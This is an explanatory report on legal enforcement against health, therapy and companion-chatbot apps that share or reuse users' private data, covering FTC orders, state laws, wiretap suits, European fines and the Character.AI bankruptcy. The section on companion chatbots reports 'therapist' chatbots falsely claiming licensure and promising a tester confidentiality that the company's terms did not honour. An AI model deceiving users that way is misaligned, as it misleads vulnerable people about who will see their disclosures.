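Outsiders can't easily check whether the six companies obey their orders. Each of the five companies with regular assessments chooses an assessor, whom the FTC can reject. GoodRx, BetterHelp, Premom and Monument send the agency only their first assessment unless it asks for more, while Cerebral must send every one. The orders do not require the companies to publish the assessments.

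In its health advertising cases, the FTC has not accused any of the six companies of breaking its order. This is only weak evidence that they complied, because the FTC may not have checked for violations, and an investigation can take years. Larger companies have faced such accusations. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over charges that it had broken a 2012 privacy order, and Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 over alleged violations of a 2011 order. The earlier orders did not prevent the alleged violations, but they made the later payments possible.

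If BetterHelp uploaded 1,000 users' addresses to Facebook again, and a court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty at the 2023 rate would be about $50 million, more than six times what the company paid the first time. The threat of such a penalty probably deters companies already under order more than the original payment does.

Several companies had already stopped much of the sharing before they settled:

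| Company | What changed | What came just before | Settlement announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flo | Stopped sending health information to Facebook in February 2019 | A newspaper report | January 2021 |
| GoodRx | Said in February 2020 that it had stopped sharing such data with Facebook | A Consumer Reports investigation | February 2023 |
| BetterHelp | Curtailed sharing in December 2020 | Press reports and complaints that year | March 2023 |
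| Monument | Removed its trackers in December 2022 | New HHS guidance | April 2024 |

These dates suggest that publicity and clear guidance often change conduct sooner than an order does. Orders may still matter, since a company may react to bad publicity partly because it expects an investigation. Flo, which denies the FTC's allegations, says that in January 2021, the month its settlement became public, it stopped sharing any information with the companies concerned.

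### A cost of business or a warning to others

Critics of small settlements can argue that a company interested only in money will share data if it expects to gain more than the likely penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. With a one in five chance of paying $7.8 million, sharing is worthwhile if it brings in more than $1.56 million in profit. GoodRx said it settled to avoid the "time and expense of protracted litigation", according to Axios' *GoodRx fined $1.5M for sharing health data with Facebook and Google* (2023), and Flo gave a similar reason. A settlement that costs less than fighting the case is unlikely to deter other companies.

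A company that depends on Facebook for new customers may lose more from an order's 20-year ban on targeting than from a one-time payment, and it also has to pay for the assessments, training and records the order requires. No published figures show how much BetterHelp's advertising suffered under its order.

The argument for the orders is that companies the FTC has never charged can learn from them what the agency expects. An FTC official told reporters that the agency expected the GoodRx case to have "a significant impact on the marketplace", Axios reported. Lawyers certainly noticed, since WSGR published its alert about BetterHelp within a week of the settlement. But other companies can treat a consent order as advice and ignore it.

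Hims & Hers is a useful test because it was a large competitor with good reason to follow these cases. The FTC alleges that it kept sharing health information until at least May 2024, 15 months after the GoodRx settlement. But the dated uploads of customer lists to Meta ended by September 2023, a month before the FTC demanded information from the company. The earlier orders may have led Hims to drop its most obvious form of sharing, but the timing could be a coincidence.

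Evidence about the wider industry is mixed. In April 2024, Ari Friedman, who studies digital health privacy at the University of Pennsylvania, still described health organizations' use of web trackers as an everyday privacy problem and urged them to audit their sites regularly, according to The Markup. Most of the apps that Georgiou and colleagues could fully test in 2026 contacted an advertising or attribution service, so the orders have not ended the practice, though more apps might have done so without them.

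The best evidence that legal pressure works is that most health care providers had removed trackers from their patient portals by 2025. But hospitals faced HHS's guidance and many private lawsuits as well as the FTC's example, and HIPAA doesn't cover many therapy apps. A better test would compare the trackers in therapy apps before and after February 2023 with those in similar apps that handle no health data, such as language-learning apps. If trackers became less common in both groups, changes in phone software or the advertising market would be a likelier cause than the FTC.

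Companies may also expect less enforcement now than in 2023. Freeman and Bowling list behavioral advertising among the subjects the FTC has moved away from under its current leadership. By the economic argument above, halving the chance of a case weakens deterrence as much as halving the payment.

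## Actions by states, users and European regulators

The FTC usually needs a broken promise to prove deception, and often needs a second statute to get any money. States, users and European regulators have other powers. California and Washington restrict the sharing of mental health data even by companies that never promised to keep it private. California also lets people claim $5,000, without having to prove a loss, when someone secretly records a confidential conversation. European regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

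### State laws on health data outside HIPAA

California originally wrote its Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) for doctors, hospitals and insurers. Since January 2023, an amendment, AB 2089, has treated a business that offers a "mental health digital service" as a health care provider. The term means an app or website that collects information about users' diagnosed or inferred mental health or substance use disorders, markets itself as facilitating mental health services, and uses the information to facilitate those services.

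Nora's therapy app would meet all three conditions whether or not her therapist bills an insurer, so the amendment fills much of the gap that HIPAA leaves. The amendment might not cover a mood diary sold as a journal, because the definition depends partly on how an app is marketed.

A covered app needs a signed authorization before it gives this information to an advertising platform for marketing. The signature must serve no other purpose, and the form must identify the recipients and what they may do with the information. Users can claim $1,000 for a negligent release without proving a loss. Civil penalties for knowingly misusing medical information for financial gain can reach $250,000 per violation.

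Users who sue over trackers may have to show that a person viewed their records. In 2014 a California appeals court rejected claims over a stolen computer that held about four million patients' records, because the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had looked at them. An app could argue that Meta's computers matched a user's record without a person viewing it.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, covers personal information that identifies a consumer's physical or mental health status, regardless of how an app markets itself. This includes data showing that someone is seeking care, and anything a company infers about a consumer's health from other data. An email address from a therapy service would probably qualify, so an enforcer in Washington would have less need for the FTC's untested argument about BetterHelp's customer lists.

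The Washington law requires separate consent for sharing health data, unless the sharing is necessary for a service the user requested. Accepting general terms does not count as consent, as is also the case under Monument's settlement with the FTC. A company needs a signed authorization to sell the data, which must name the buyer and expires after a year. The law counts any exchange for something of value as a sale, which could include an app giving a platform data in return for advertising services.

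| Law | Data it covers | What an app needs before sharing for advertising | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's CMIA, as amended | Mental health and substance use information collected by a mental health service | A separate signed authorization | Public prosecutors; users |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Anything that identifies a person's health status | Separate consent, or a signed authorization for a sale | Attorney general; users who lost money or property |
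| California Consumer Privacy Act | Personal information in general | A working way to opt out | Attorney general and a privacy agency; users only for some data breaches |

Users suing under Washington law must show an injury to their "business or property", so embarrassment is not enough. Someone who paid extra for a private therapy service can argue that they meet this requirement, but someone who used a free mood diary has very little basis for doing so.

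The early cases under these laws reveal little about therapy apps. The first widely reported suit under Washington's act, filed in February 2025, accused Amazon of collecting location data through SDKs in other companies' apps. California's attorney general used the older CMIA against the fertility app Glow, which paid $250,000 in 2020, but that case mainly concerned security flaws.

California's 2025 settlement with Healthline, a health information website, resembles the FTC's advertising cases. The state brought the case under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets companies share most data until a user objects. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that Healthline kept sending data to advertisers after readers had opted out, including article titles suggesting that the reader had just received a diagnosis. Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million, then the largest settlement under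 the act, and to stop sharing such titles.

The Texas judge who ruled against HHS had refused to treat a visit to a page about an illness as evidence that the visitor had it. California's main charge against Healthline did not depend on that inference, because the company's alleged failure to honor opt-outs would be illegal whatever the articles were about.

States can also use their general consumer laws, as California and Utah did when they sued Hims & Hers with the FTC in July 2026. Five more states joined them in November. Utah alleges that the company gave people no clear chance to opt out of sharing sensitive health information, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC and State Enforcement Action Highlights Expanding Privacy Risks*. The sums states win can be far larger than the FTC's. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its privacy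 practices, as Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports. A platform that receives data from a small therapy app might face an order that large, though the app itself never would.

### How a tracker becomes an eavesdropper

Legislators wrote wiretap laws to stop people from secretly listening to telephone calls. Users who apply these laws to an app argue that they were having a conversation with the app, the tracker was a recording device and the advertising platform was the eavesdropper. An intake questionnaire suits this argument well because the app asks questions and the user answers them.

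The main defense to users' wiretapping claims is consent. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one party's consent is normally enough, and the company behind an app consents by installing the tracker. To overcome that defense, users must show that someone intercepted the conversation to commit a crime or another legal wrong. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) requires everyone's consent, so users generally prefer to sue under it.

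Another defense is that the tracker company was not a separate listener. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in California compared an analytics company to a tape recorder that Noom, a weight-loss company, had used on its own conversations, because the analytics company did not use the data for itself. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge of the same court asked whether the tracker company was capable of using the data for its own purposes. Meta would struggle under either test, since its standard terms let it use event data to improve its products. A contractor that may use the data only on the app's instructions has a much better defense.

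Users must also show a concrete injury to sue in federal court. Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026) describes a suit alleging that pixels on food banks' websites revealed visitors' financial hardship, disabilities and urgent need for food. The judge dismissed it, partly because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged an injury and partly because they had consented, but allowed them to try again. That result is hard to reconcile with a 2025 decision in which another judge ruled that a woman was sufficiently injured by the disclosure that she was probably looking for eating disorder treatment.

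### Frasco v. Flo Health

The most important of these cases began in 2021, when users sued Flo and four companies that had allegedly received their data. It concerns the same events as the FTC's settlement with Flo. In May 2025, Judge James Donato certified two classes, which allowed the users in each to pursue their claims together. Both classes covered people who entered menstruation or pregnancy information between November 2016 and February 2019.

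The nationwide class sued Flo for breach of contract, intrusion on privacy and violation of the CMIA. The California class brought a claim against Flo under the state constitution and a wiretap claim against Google and Meta. All but one of the defendants avoided a verdict:

| Company | What happened | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| AppsFlyer | Users dropped their claims in 2022 | None |
| Flurry | Settled in March 2025 | $3.5 million |
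| Google | Agreed to settle in July 2025, two weeks before trial | $48 million |
| Flo | Settled on July 31, 2025, during the trial | $8 million |
| Meta | Lost a jury verdict on August 1, 2025 | Not yet decided |

The amounts come from Courthouse News' *Menstrual app privacy suit nears $56 million payday* (2025). The dates of Flo's settlement and the verdict come from *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, by the users' lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow. Flo, Google and Flurry deny wrongdoing, according to Open Class Actions' *Flo App Class Action Settlement Notice*.

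#### What the jury heard

Judge Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the trial evidence in *Frasco v. Flo Health, Inc* (2025). Serge Egelman, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested old versions of Flo's app and captured their network traffic. Each time a user answered a sign-up question and tapped "Next", Flo's code passed a label to Meta's code, which recorded the label and sent it to Meta with identifiers for the phone.

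When a user chose "I want to get pregnant", Meta received an event called "R_CHOOSE_GOAL" with the value "GOAL:GET_PREGNANT". For some questions, Meta received less detail. When a user gave the date of her last period, for example, the event showed only that she knew the date. But Meta also received Flo's calculation of where she was in her cycle.

Flo had left the trial before the jury deliberated, and Meta chose not to present further evidence after the users finished their case. After about three hours, the jury unanimously found that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded the users' conversations without consent. Meta "vigorously" disagrees, according to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*.

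#### Why the judge upheld the verdict

Meta asked Donato to overturn the verdict, and in September 2025 he refused. Meta had argued, among other things, that it received a separate, later message from Flo and never listened to the user. California's courts distinguish between recording a conversation and repeating it secondhand. Donato held that the jury could reasonably find that Meta had recorded the conversation, because its code captured each answer as the app processed it.

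His reasoning suggests a limit on wiretap claims. When BetterHelp uploaded lists of former customers' email addresses, it looked much more like repeating a conversation afterward than eavesdropping on it. Wiretap law may also be harder to apply to data that an app forwards from its own server than to data a tracker takes directly from a phone.

Meta also argued that it had not acted intentionally, since it had told developers not to send health information, but the evidence against this was strong. A Meta privacy manager testified that he had known since 2016 that the SDK might transmit such information, but Meta did not restrict it until several months after February 2019. Two of the custom audiences Flo used for advertising drew on events from the app. The FTC had said in its own case that Facebook did not know Flo's events contained health data. The trial record is less favorable to Meta,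 although much of it concerned a general risk rather than Flo in particular.

Meta argued that users had consented, citing a 2018 policy that told Facebook users other companies might report "how you use their services". Donato thought a reasonable reader could miss that this included answers about her menstrual cycle. Flo's policy had promised not to share such information with other companies. A wiretap claim does not require a false promise, but a promise like Flo's makes consent much harder to prove. The claim would probably fail if an app clearly told users which answers Meta would receive and asked for their permission first.

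Other defendants may do better than Meta. Donato repeatedly faulted the company for speculating where it had offered no evidence. Meta had withdrawn its argument that the users sued too late, and it never showed the jury the 2019 newspaper report about Flo. A jury's verdict also sets no precedent for other courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping*.

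#### How $5,000 becomes billions

Under CIPA, a person can claim $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater. Donato held that the court can't award less because a violation was minor, as it could under the federal Wiretap Act. The users want one payment of $5,000 for each member of the California class, which their lawyers estimated at 1.4 million to 1.6 million people. The total depends heavily on who gets paid and what counts as a violation:

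| Assumption | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Meta pays for every class member, high estimate | 1.6 million × $5,000 | $8 billion |
| Meta pays for every class member, low estimate | 1.4 million × $5,000 | $7 billion |
| Only 6% of the larger class files claims | 96,000 × $5,000 | $480 million |
| Each of five sign-up answers counts separately | 1.6 million × 5 × $5,000 | $40 billion |

Nobody has asked for the last of these sums, but it shows how quickly a per-violation penalty grows when software repeats the same act for every user. Even $480 million would be more than 60 times what BetterHelp paid the FTC. That amount is a realistic possibility because the users' lawyers have said they will propose paying only people who submit claims, though the prospect of $5,000 should lead more than 6% of users to do so.

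Meta may have a constitutional defense to the larger figures. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers California held that fixed damages can violate due process when their total is wildly out of proportion to the offense. Meta raised excessive damages in only one sentence of its challenge to the class, and Donato disregarded that sentence.

Judge Donato signaled in September 2025 that he favored the users' plan for damages (Bloomberg Law, *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users*, 2025). Meta was already preparing to appeal (Grande, *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions*, 2025). In August 2026 the damages were still only a possibility, but they could reach $6 billion (Dinzeo and Swift, *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion*, 2026). That would pay 1.2 million people $5,000 each.

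#### What the settlements pay

The settlements with Google, Flo and Flurry total $59.5 million. Shared among 12 million people, that is about $5 each before legal fees. Claimants will get more because most people do not claim. In December 2025, the users' lawyers expected 6% to claim and to receive $25 to $96 on average, with Californians getting twice as much as others. Donato called a 6% claims rate a "failure" and pressed Flo to advertise the settlement on TikTok. Flo had resisted doing so because it feared fraud.

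Finding the class members involved sharing more of their data. Flo handed over about 3 million email addresses, and the lawyers planned to hire a company to "enrich" the records and to obtain IP addresses from Meta. BetterHelp's refunds involved sharing less customer data.

On October 29, 2026, Donato said he would give the settlements final approval but cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. The FTC had obtained no money from Flo over the same conduct.

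### The contrary ruling on an eating disorder site

A month after Donato upheld the verdict, another judge of the same court rejected a wiretap claim about mental health. The plaintiff was diagnosed with anorexia in 2021. In June 2022 she visited the website of Eating Recovery Center, a treatment company, and began seeing its advertisements on Facebook the same day. The company had told visitors that communications with it were "100% confidential" and that it would never share their personal information.

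In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who is also hearing the case against Hims & Hers, accepted much of the plaintiff's argument. The page addresses Meta received showed that she had read about anorexia, looked at treatment options and at least opened a self-assessment. He held that the addresses were the contents of a communication and that disclosing them was a real injury.

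She had sued under Section 631 of CIPA, which forbids reading a message or trying to learn its contents while it is "in transit". She lost because Meta received its data about 0.2 seconds after the website received the visitor's action, and could process the data only after that. Chhabria acknowledged that it was strange for liability to depend on a fraction of a second. He also rejected the argument that Meta broke the law merely by intercepting the message to read it later. CIPA is a criminal statute, so where its wording was ambiguous he chose the narrower meaning, though "without a great deal of confidence".

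The Flo jury had considered Section 632, which forbids recording a confidential communication and does not mention transit. Chhabria wrote that this section would seem to cover the kind of recording alleged against Meta. The two rulings therefore conflict less than their results suggest, and Section 632 is worth considering first for a user who wants to sue a platform.

Users may have a stronger wiretap claim against the platform that received their answers than against the app company that sent them. Section 631 expressly covers a company that helps someone else eavesdrop, and the claim against Eating Recovery Center relied on that provision, but the part of Section 632 used against Meta has no similar language about helpers.

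Chhabria called CIPA's language "a total mess" and urged California to rewrite it. In June 2025 the state senate passed SB 690, a bill to exempt tracking for a "commercial business purpose". The exemption would remove companies' uncertainty by ending most of these claims. A better amendment would update the law's wording but keep liability for secretly recording sensitive answers.

### BetterHelp and Cerebral users

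BetterHelp users sued the company in 2023, and their case is still at an early stage. In October 2024, Judge Richard Seeborg let them proceed with two claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *BetterHelp Wiretap Class Action Claims Survive Motion to Dismiss* (2024). One is that BetterHelp's assurances of confidentiality were part of its contract with users. The other relies on the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits when communication service providers may disclose messages. BetterHelp had argued that the act applies only to internet providers.

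Judge Seeborg refused to order BetterHelp to change its conduct. According to a summary of *In re BetterHelp, Inc. Data Disclosure Cases*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the users had not alleged a continuing risk and the FTC's order was adequate. The FTC's settlement thus left the users to seek mainly money. Even a modest award to each of them would total far more than the settlement's $7.8 million payment.

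He also dismissed their CMIA claims for good. Users have fared poorly under the act in all three cases. Donato said the evidence against Flo presented an "insurmountable problem" because it did not fit the law's definitions of a patient, a provider or medical information. Chhabria said he would rule for Eating Recovery Center on the CMIA claim too. But the conduct at issue in the Flo and BetterHelp cases largely ended before California's 2023 amendment, so these results do not show whether a claim against a therapy app would succeed today.

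BetterHelp tried to make the plaintiffs reveal their names publicly, but Seeborg refused in August 2025, reasoning that this could intrude on their privacy more than the data sharing they had sued over, according to Bloomberg Law's *Betterhelp Bid to Reveal Plaintiffs’ Names in Privacy Suit Fails* (2025). In February 2026 the plaintiffs amended their complaint and limited the CIPA claim to Californians, according to MLex's *Privacy plaintiffs narrow claims in BetterHelp data-sharing class action* (2026). That would greatly reduce the number of people who could seek $5,000 under that claim.

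BetterHelp may not bear the whole cost of the case. A court ruled in October 2025 that an insurer had a duty to defend it against the users' suit, and the two companies later settled their coverage dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *BetterHelp, Loews Insurer Settle Coverage Case Over Privacy Suit* (2026). Insurance makes it more likely that users can collect an award, but it weakens the deterrent unless the insurer raises its premiums or demands better practices.

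In February 2024, a judge declined to dismiss a suit by Cerebral's users involving Meta. A later decision in a broader case may help them. In November 2026, a federal judge in California certified four classes of Facebook users who allege that Meta collected their health information through trackers on health care providers' websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. Certification means that one trial could decide the claims of a very large group, which is what made the Flo verdict so expensive. It does not establish that Meta broke the law.

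### Health data under European law

The EU's GDPR treats data about a person's physical or mental health as a "special category", which a company may not use or share unless an exception applies. For advertising, the only realistic exception is the person's explicit consent. To establish a violation, a regulator doesn't have to show that the company broke a promise or caused an injury.

European courts have also accepted inferences about health more readily than the Texas judge did. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that customers' orders for nonprescription medicines from a German pharmacy selling through Amazon were health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else. By the same reasoning, a completed depression questionnaire would be health data even if some people fill it in for a relative.

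Norway's case against the gay dating app Grindr is the closest European test of the FTC's theory about email addresses. The country's data protection authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner, about €6 million, for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. It treated use of the app alone as information about sexual orientation, which is a special category of data, as health is. The Oslo District Court upheld the fine in July 2024. Using a therapy app similarly suggests something about a person's mental health, though the inference is weaker for an app that many people use just to relax.

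Regulators have applied these rules to health websites:

| Decision | What the regulator found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctissimo, France, May 2023 | Collected health data through quizzes without explicit consent, kept data too long, and set advertising cookies without consent | €380,000 |
| Apoteket, Sweden, August 2024 | Sent customers' data to Meta through a pixel because of inadequate safeguards | 37 million kronor, about €3.2 million |
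| Six websites, Norway, June 2025 | Shared visitors' data unlawfully through tracking pixels | 250,000 kroner, about €22,000, for one site; reprimands for five |

Doctissimo publishes health articles and quizzes. The charity Privacy International complained about it in 2020 after testing websites that offered information on depression. France's regulator, the CNIL, found that people taking health quizzes received no particular warning and had no means of giving explicit consent. Doctissimo also set two advertising cookies after a visitor had clicked to refuse all cookies. The CNIL fined Doctissimo €280,000 under the GDPR and €100,000 under France's cookie rules.

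The Norwegian cases involved some of the most vulnerable people in any tracking case. One website was for children with a parent in prison. The regulator fined only 116111.no, an emergency service for children facing violence, abuse or neglect. Visiting that site can reveal a child's distress even if the child types nothing. Because the fine was small and a public body runs the service, the decision shows more about what the law forbids than about what would deter a company that profits from advertising.

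Europe's strict rules do not always lead to large penalties. Doctissimo paid about a twentieth of what BetterHelp paid, but its case included a finding that it had broken the law. The FTC's settlements contain no such finding.

### Vastaamo and the difference between a leak and a sale

The most harmful known exposure of therapy records was at Vastaamo, a chain of psychotherapy clinics in Finland. An intruder copied its patient database, which had been open to the internet without adequate protection. In October 2020, an extortionist demanded about €450,000 in bitcoin and began publishing patients' records. When the company refused to pay, he emailed patients and demanded €200 from each to keep their therapy notes private.

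Georgiou and colleagues report that 36,000 patients were affected, that many were extremely traumatized, and that a few died by suicide. This is far stronger evidence of harm than the FTC offered in any of its advertising cases. The extortionist read notes of what patients had told their therapists and used them against those patients. An advertising platform usually receives less detail and has a commercial reason not to frighten the people whose data it holds.

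Finland's regulator fined Vastaamo €608,000 in December 2021 for poor security and for failing to report an earlier breach. Unlike BetterHelp, Vastaamo had not chosen to disclose data. The company was already bankrupt when it was fined. In April 2024, a Finnish court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of the intrusion and the extortion and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. He denied the charges and appealed.

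Enforcers should demand different remedies for poor security and deliberate sharing. Encryption and tighter access controls might have protected Vastaamo's patients, but they would not have helped BetterHelp's users, because BetterHelp's own staff sent the data. Consent can make sharing lawful, but it does not address poor security, which patients do not agree to.

Apoteket had switched on a pixel feature that sent customers' contact details to Meta, without intending to share so much, and Sweden's regulator treated this as a security failure. A company that installs a tracker in its app without checking what it collects has made a similar mistake. But if its engineers have read the event data and kept sending it, as Monument's allegedly did, the company can no longer call the disclosure an accident.

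## Actions against companion chatbots over private conversations

A company that runs a companion chatbot can misuse private messages by training its own model on them, even if it never sends them to an advertiser. South Korea's privacy regulator penalized a company for doing this in April 2021, three months after the FTC announced its settlement with Flo.

### Scatter Lab and Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, ran two apps that analyzed relationships, Science of Love and Text At. Users uploaded their conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk, and the apps estimated how the other person felt about them. In December 2020 the company released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people talked to it before Scatter Lab withdrew it about three weeks later.

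The Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users of the older apps without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Luda's replies came from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, so a stranger could receive a sentence that a woman had written to her boyfriend.

Scatter Lab treated logging in as consent to the older apps' privacy policies, which listed developing new services among the uses of data. The commission held that people seeking relationship advice could not have expected their messages to be used in a chatbot. A company that relies on a phrase like "to improve our services" for its LLM companion has much the same problem, at least in a country that requires specific consent. In the United States, the FTC would still have to prove deception or unfairness.

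Scatter Lab's penalty was 103.3 million won (about $93,000), or 15 cents for each user whose messages it had used. In June 2025, a Seoul court awarded some of the users who sued between 100,000 and 400,000 won each (roughly $70 to $290). Neither amount accounts for the people on the other side of the uploaded conversations, many of whom had never used the apps.

### Replika in Italy

Replika is a companion app from Luka, a San Francisco company. Users can treat it as a friend, a partner or a mentor. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. The app asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, which could not keep children out. The Garante suspended the order that June on condition that Luka fix the problems.

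In April 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined Luka, the company behind the Replika chatbot, €5 million. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for everything it does with personal data. The Garante found that at the time of its 2023 order Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it did not check ages although it said it excluded minors. Luka later added age checks, but the Garante found flaws in those too. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind the app. Italian law gave the company 30 days to appeal or to close the case by paying half the fine.

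The fine is about 13 times what Doctissimo paid in France. But the findings are based on the GDPR's ordinary rules, not its stricter rules for health data, so the case does not settle what a company must do before it stores an account of someone's depression or trains a model on it.

### Who makes a chatbot's promise

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC, state attorneys general and licensing boards to investigate "therapist" chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters and talk to them. The groups' main complaint was that the chatbots claimed to be licensed. They also objected that the chatbots promised confidentiality while the companies' terms allowed other uses of the conversations.

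In later testing by the Consumer Federation of America and the US PIRG Education Fund, a Character.AI therapist chatbot told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes the exchange from a court filing by the states.

The Character.AI reply is close in wording to BetterHelp's promise that answers would "stay private between you and your counselor". But a BetterHelp employee wrote that promise and the company displayed it to everyone, while a model generated the Character.AI reply for one tester, in a role that a user may have designed. Character.AI could argue that the reply was fiction, and that the company warned users not to believe what characters tell them.

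That defense is reasonable for a pirate or a cartoon character, but weaker for a character called a therapist, because a reasonable user who has just described a suicidal thought is serious when asking who will see it. The company also controls the model and could make every character answer that question accurately. Once regulators or testers have shown it inaccurate answers, it can no longer say that it did not know about them.

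Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation of Meta and Character.AI in August 2025, partly over how they handle private conversations. He said that their chatbots claim conversations are confidential, but the terms of service show that the companies log them and use them for targeted advertising and to develop their algorithms.

The FTC has so far asked companies about their companion chatbots but has not brought charges over what the chatbots do with data. On September 11, 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The agency can issue such orders for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Its study of social media companies took almost four years, from the orders in December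 2020 to the report in September 2024, so this one may not give enforcers guidance soon.

### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes it as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The suit mostly concerns what the chatbots allegedly said to children, but it also includes claims about data.

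The state alleges that the company collected and processed children's data without verifiable parental consent, according to State AG Report. It also accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its language model and of hiding how it used children's data, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports. As in the Scatter Lab case, but this time in an American court, the company is accused of using information for a purpose other than the one people disclosed it for.

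Kentucky also relies on its Consumer Data Protection Act, which may be the weaker part of the case. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, a week before the suit, so it is hard to apply to years of earlier training. It also requires the attorney general to give a company 30 days to fix a violation before suing, and the company could argue that the state did not do so, since the act had been in effect for only seven days. The act's definition of sensitive data covers a mental health "diagnosis" but does not mention other disclosures of distress, such as a teenager telling a chatbot that she wants to die. Data from a child would qualify if the company knew the child was under 13, which is why the state stresses the missing age checks.

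The case can continue despite the company's bankruptcy. Chapter 11 pauses most lawsuits, but a state can continue one that enforces its consumer laws. The state must collect any money through the bankruptcy court. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana, as defendants.

### AI suppliers as eavesdroppers

Users may be able to sue the companies that supply an app's AI under California's wiretap law. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called companies such as Verizon sued Google over software that transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the staff. Google argued that it only supplied a tool, because its contracts barred it from using the calls for its own purposes without permission. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the claim proceed because the customers had plausibly alleged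 that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its models.

In August 2025 another judge of the same court let a similar claim proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes phone orders for pizza restaurants. ConverseNow allegedly did use the calls to improve its products.

These early rulings do not establish liability, but they matter for the many therapy and coaching apps that send users' messages to an outside AI company. A contract that forbids training on the messages would help the AI company if the judge considers what it did with them, but not necessarily if the test is what it is able to do. The eavesdropping theory does not fit a companion company that runs its own model, because that company is a party to the conversation.

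### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it sells assets or reorganizes its debts under court supervision. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company told users that it was seeking to sell, license or dispose of all or nearly all of its assets. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

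The assets included the platform's conversations. State attorneys general say that more than 21 million US accounts have chat histories, and that more than 2.1 million of those accounts belong to people registered as minors.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 12 | Character Technologies files for bankruptcy |
| October 14 | Attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer |
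| October 27 | The US Trustee asks for a privacy ombudsman |
| November 4 | The court approves the rules for bidding |
| November 14 | The company names an opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million |
| November 18 | The US Trustee appoints Lucy L. Thomson as ombudsman |
| Late November | 42 attorneys general object to the sale |
| December 2 | The company announces the winning bids |
| December 7 and 8 | Hearing on whether to approve the sales |

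#### What the states asked for

Several states had been investigating Character.AI since a 2024 suit over a child's suicide and had identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general told the court what they would expect of a buyer.

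*Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) describes four of the nine conditions. A buyer would have to check users' ages effectively and remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. It could not train models on chats beyond what users had consented to. A user's choice to opt out of advertising would have to apply to her whole account, not just one device.

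*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company then published a 48-page model contract for buyers of everything outside a separate Disney deal, and that the contract contained none of the nine conditions. The conditions could still matter, because the judge can write protections into the order approving a sale.

#### Whether the privacy policy permits the transfer

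In 2005, Congress added a rule to bankruptcy law that restricts some sales of customer data, after a failed online toy store tried to sell a customer list it had promised never to share. The rule applies only if the company's privacy policy, on the day it filed for bankruptcy, prohibited the transfer of personally identifiable information to unaffiliated companies. In that case, the sale must be consistent with the policy, or the court can approve it only after an independent ombudsman has been appointed and the judge has held a hearing.

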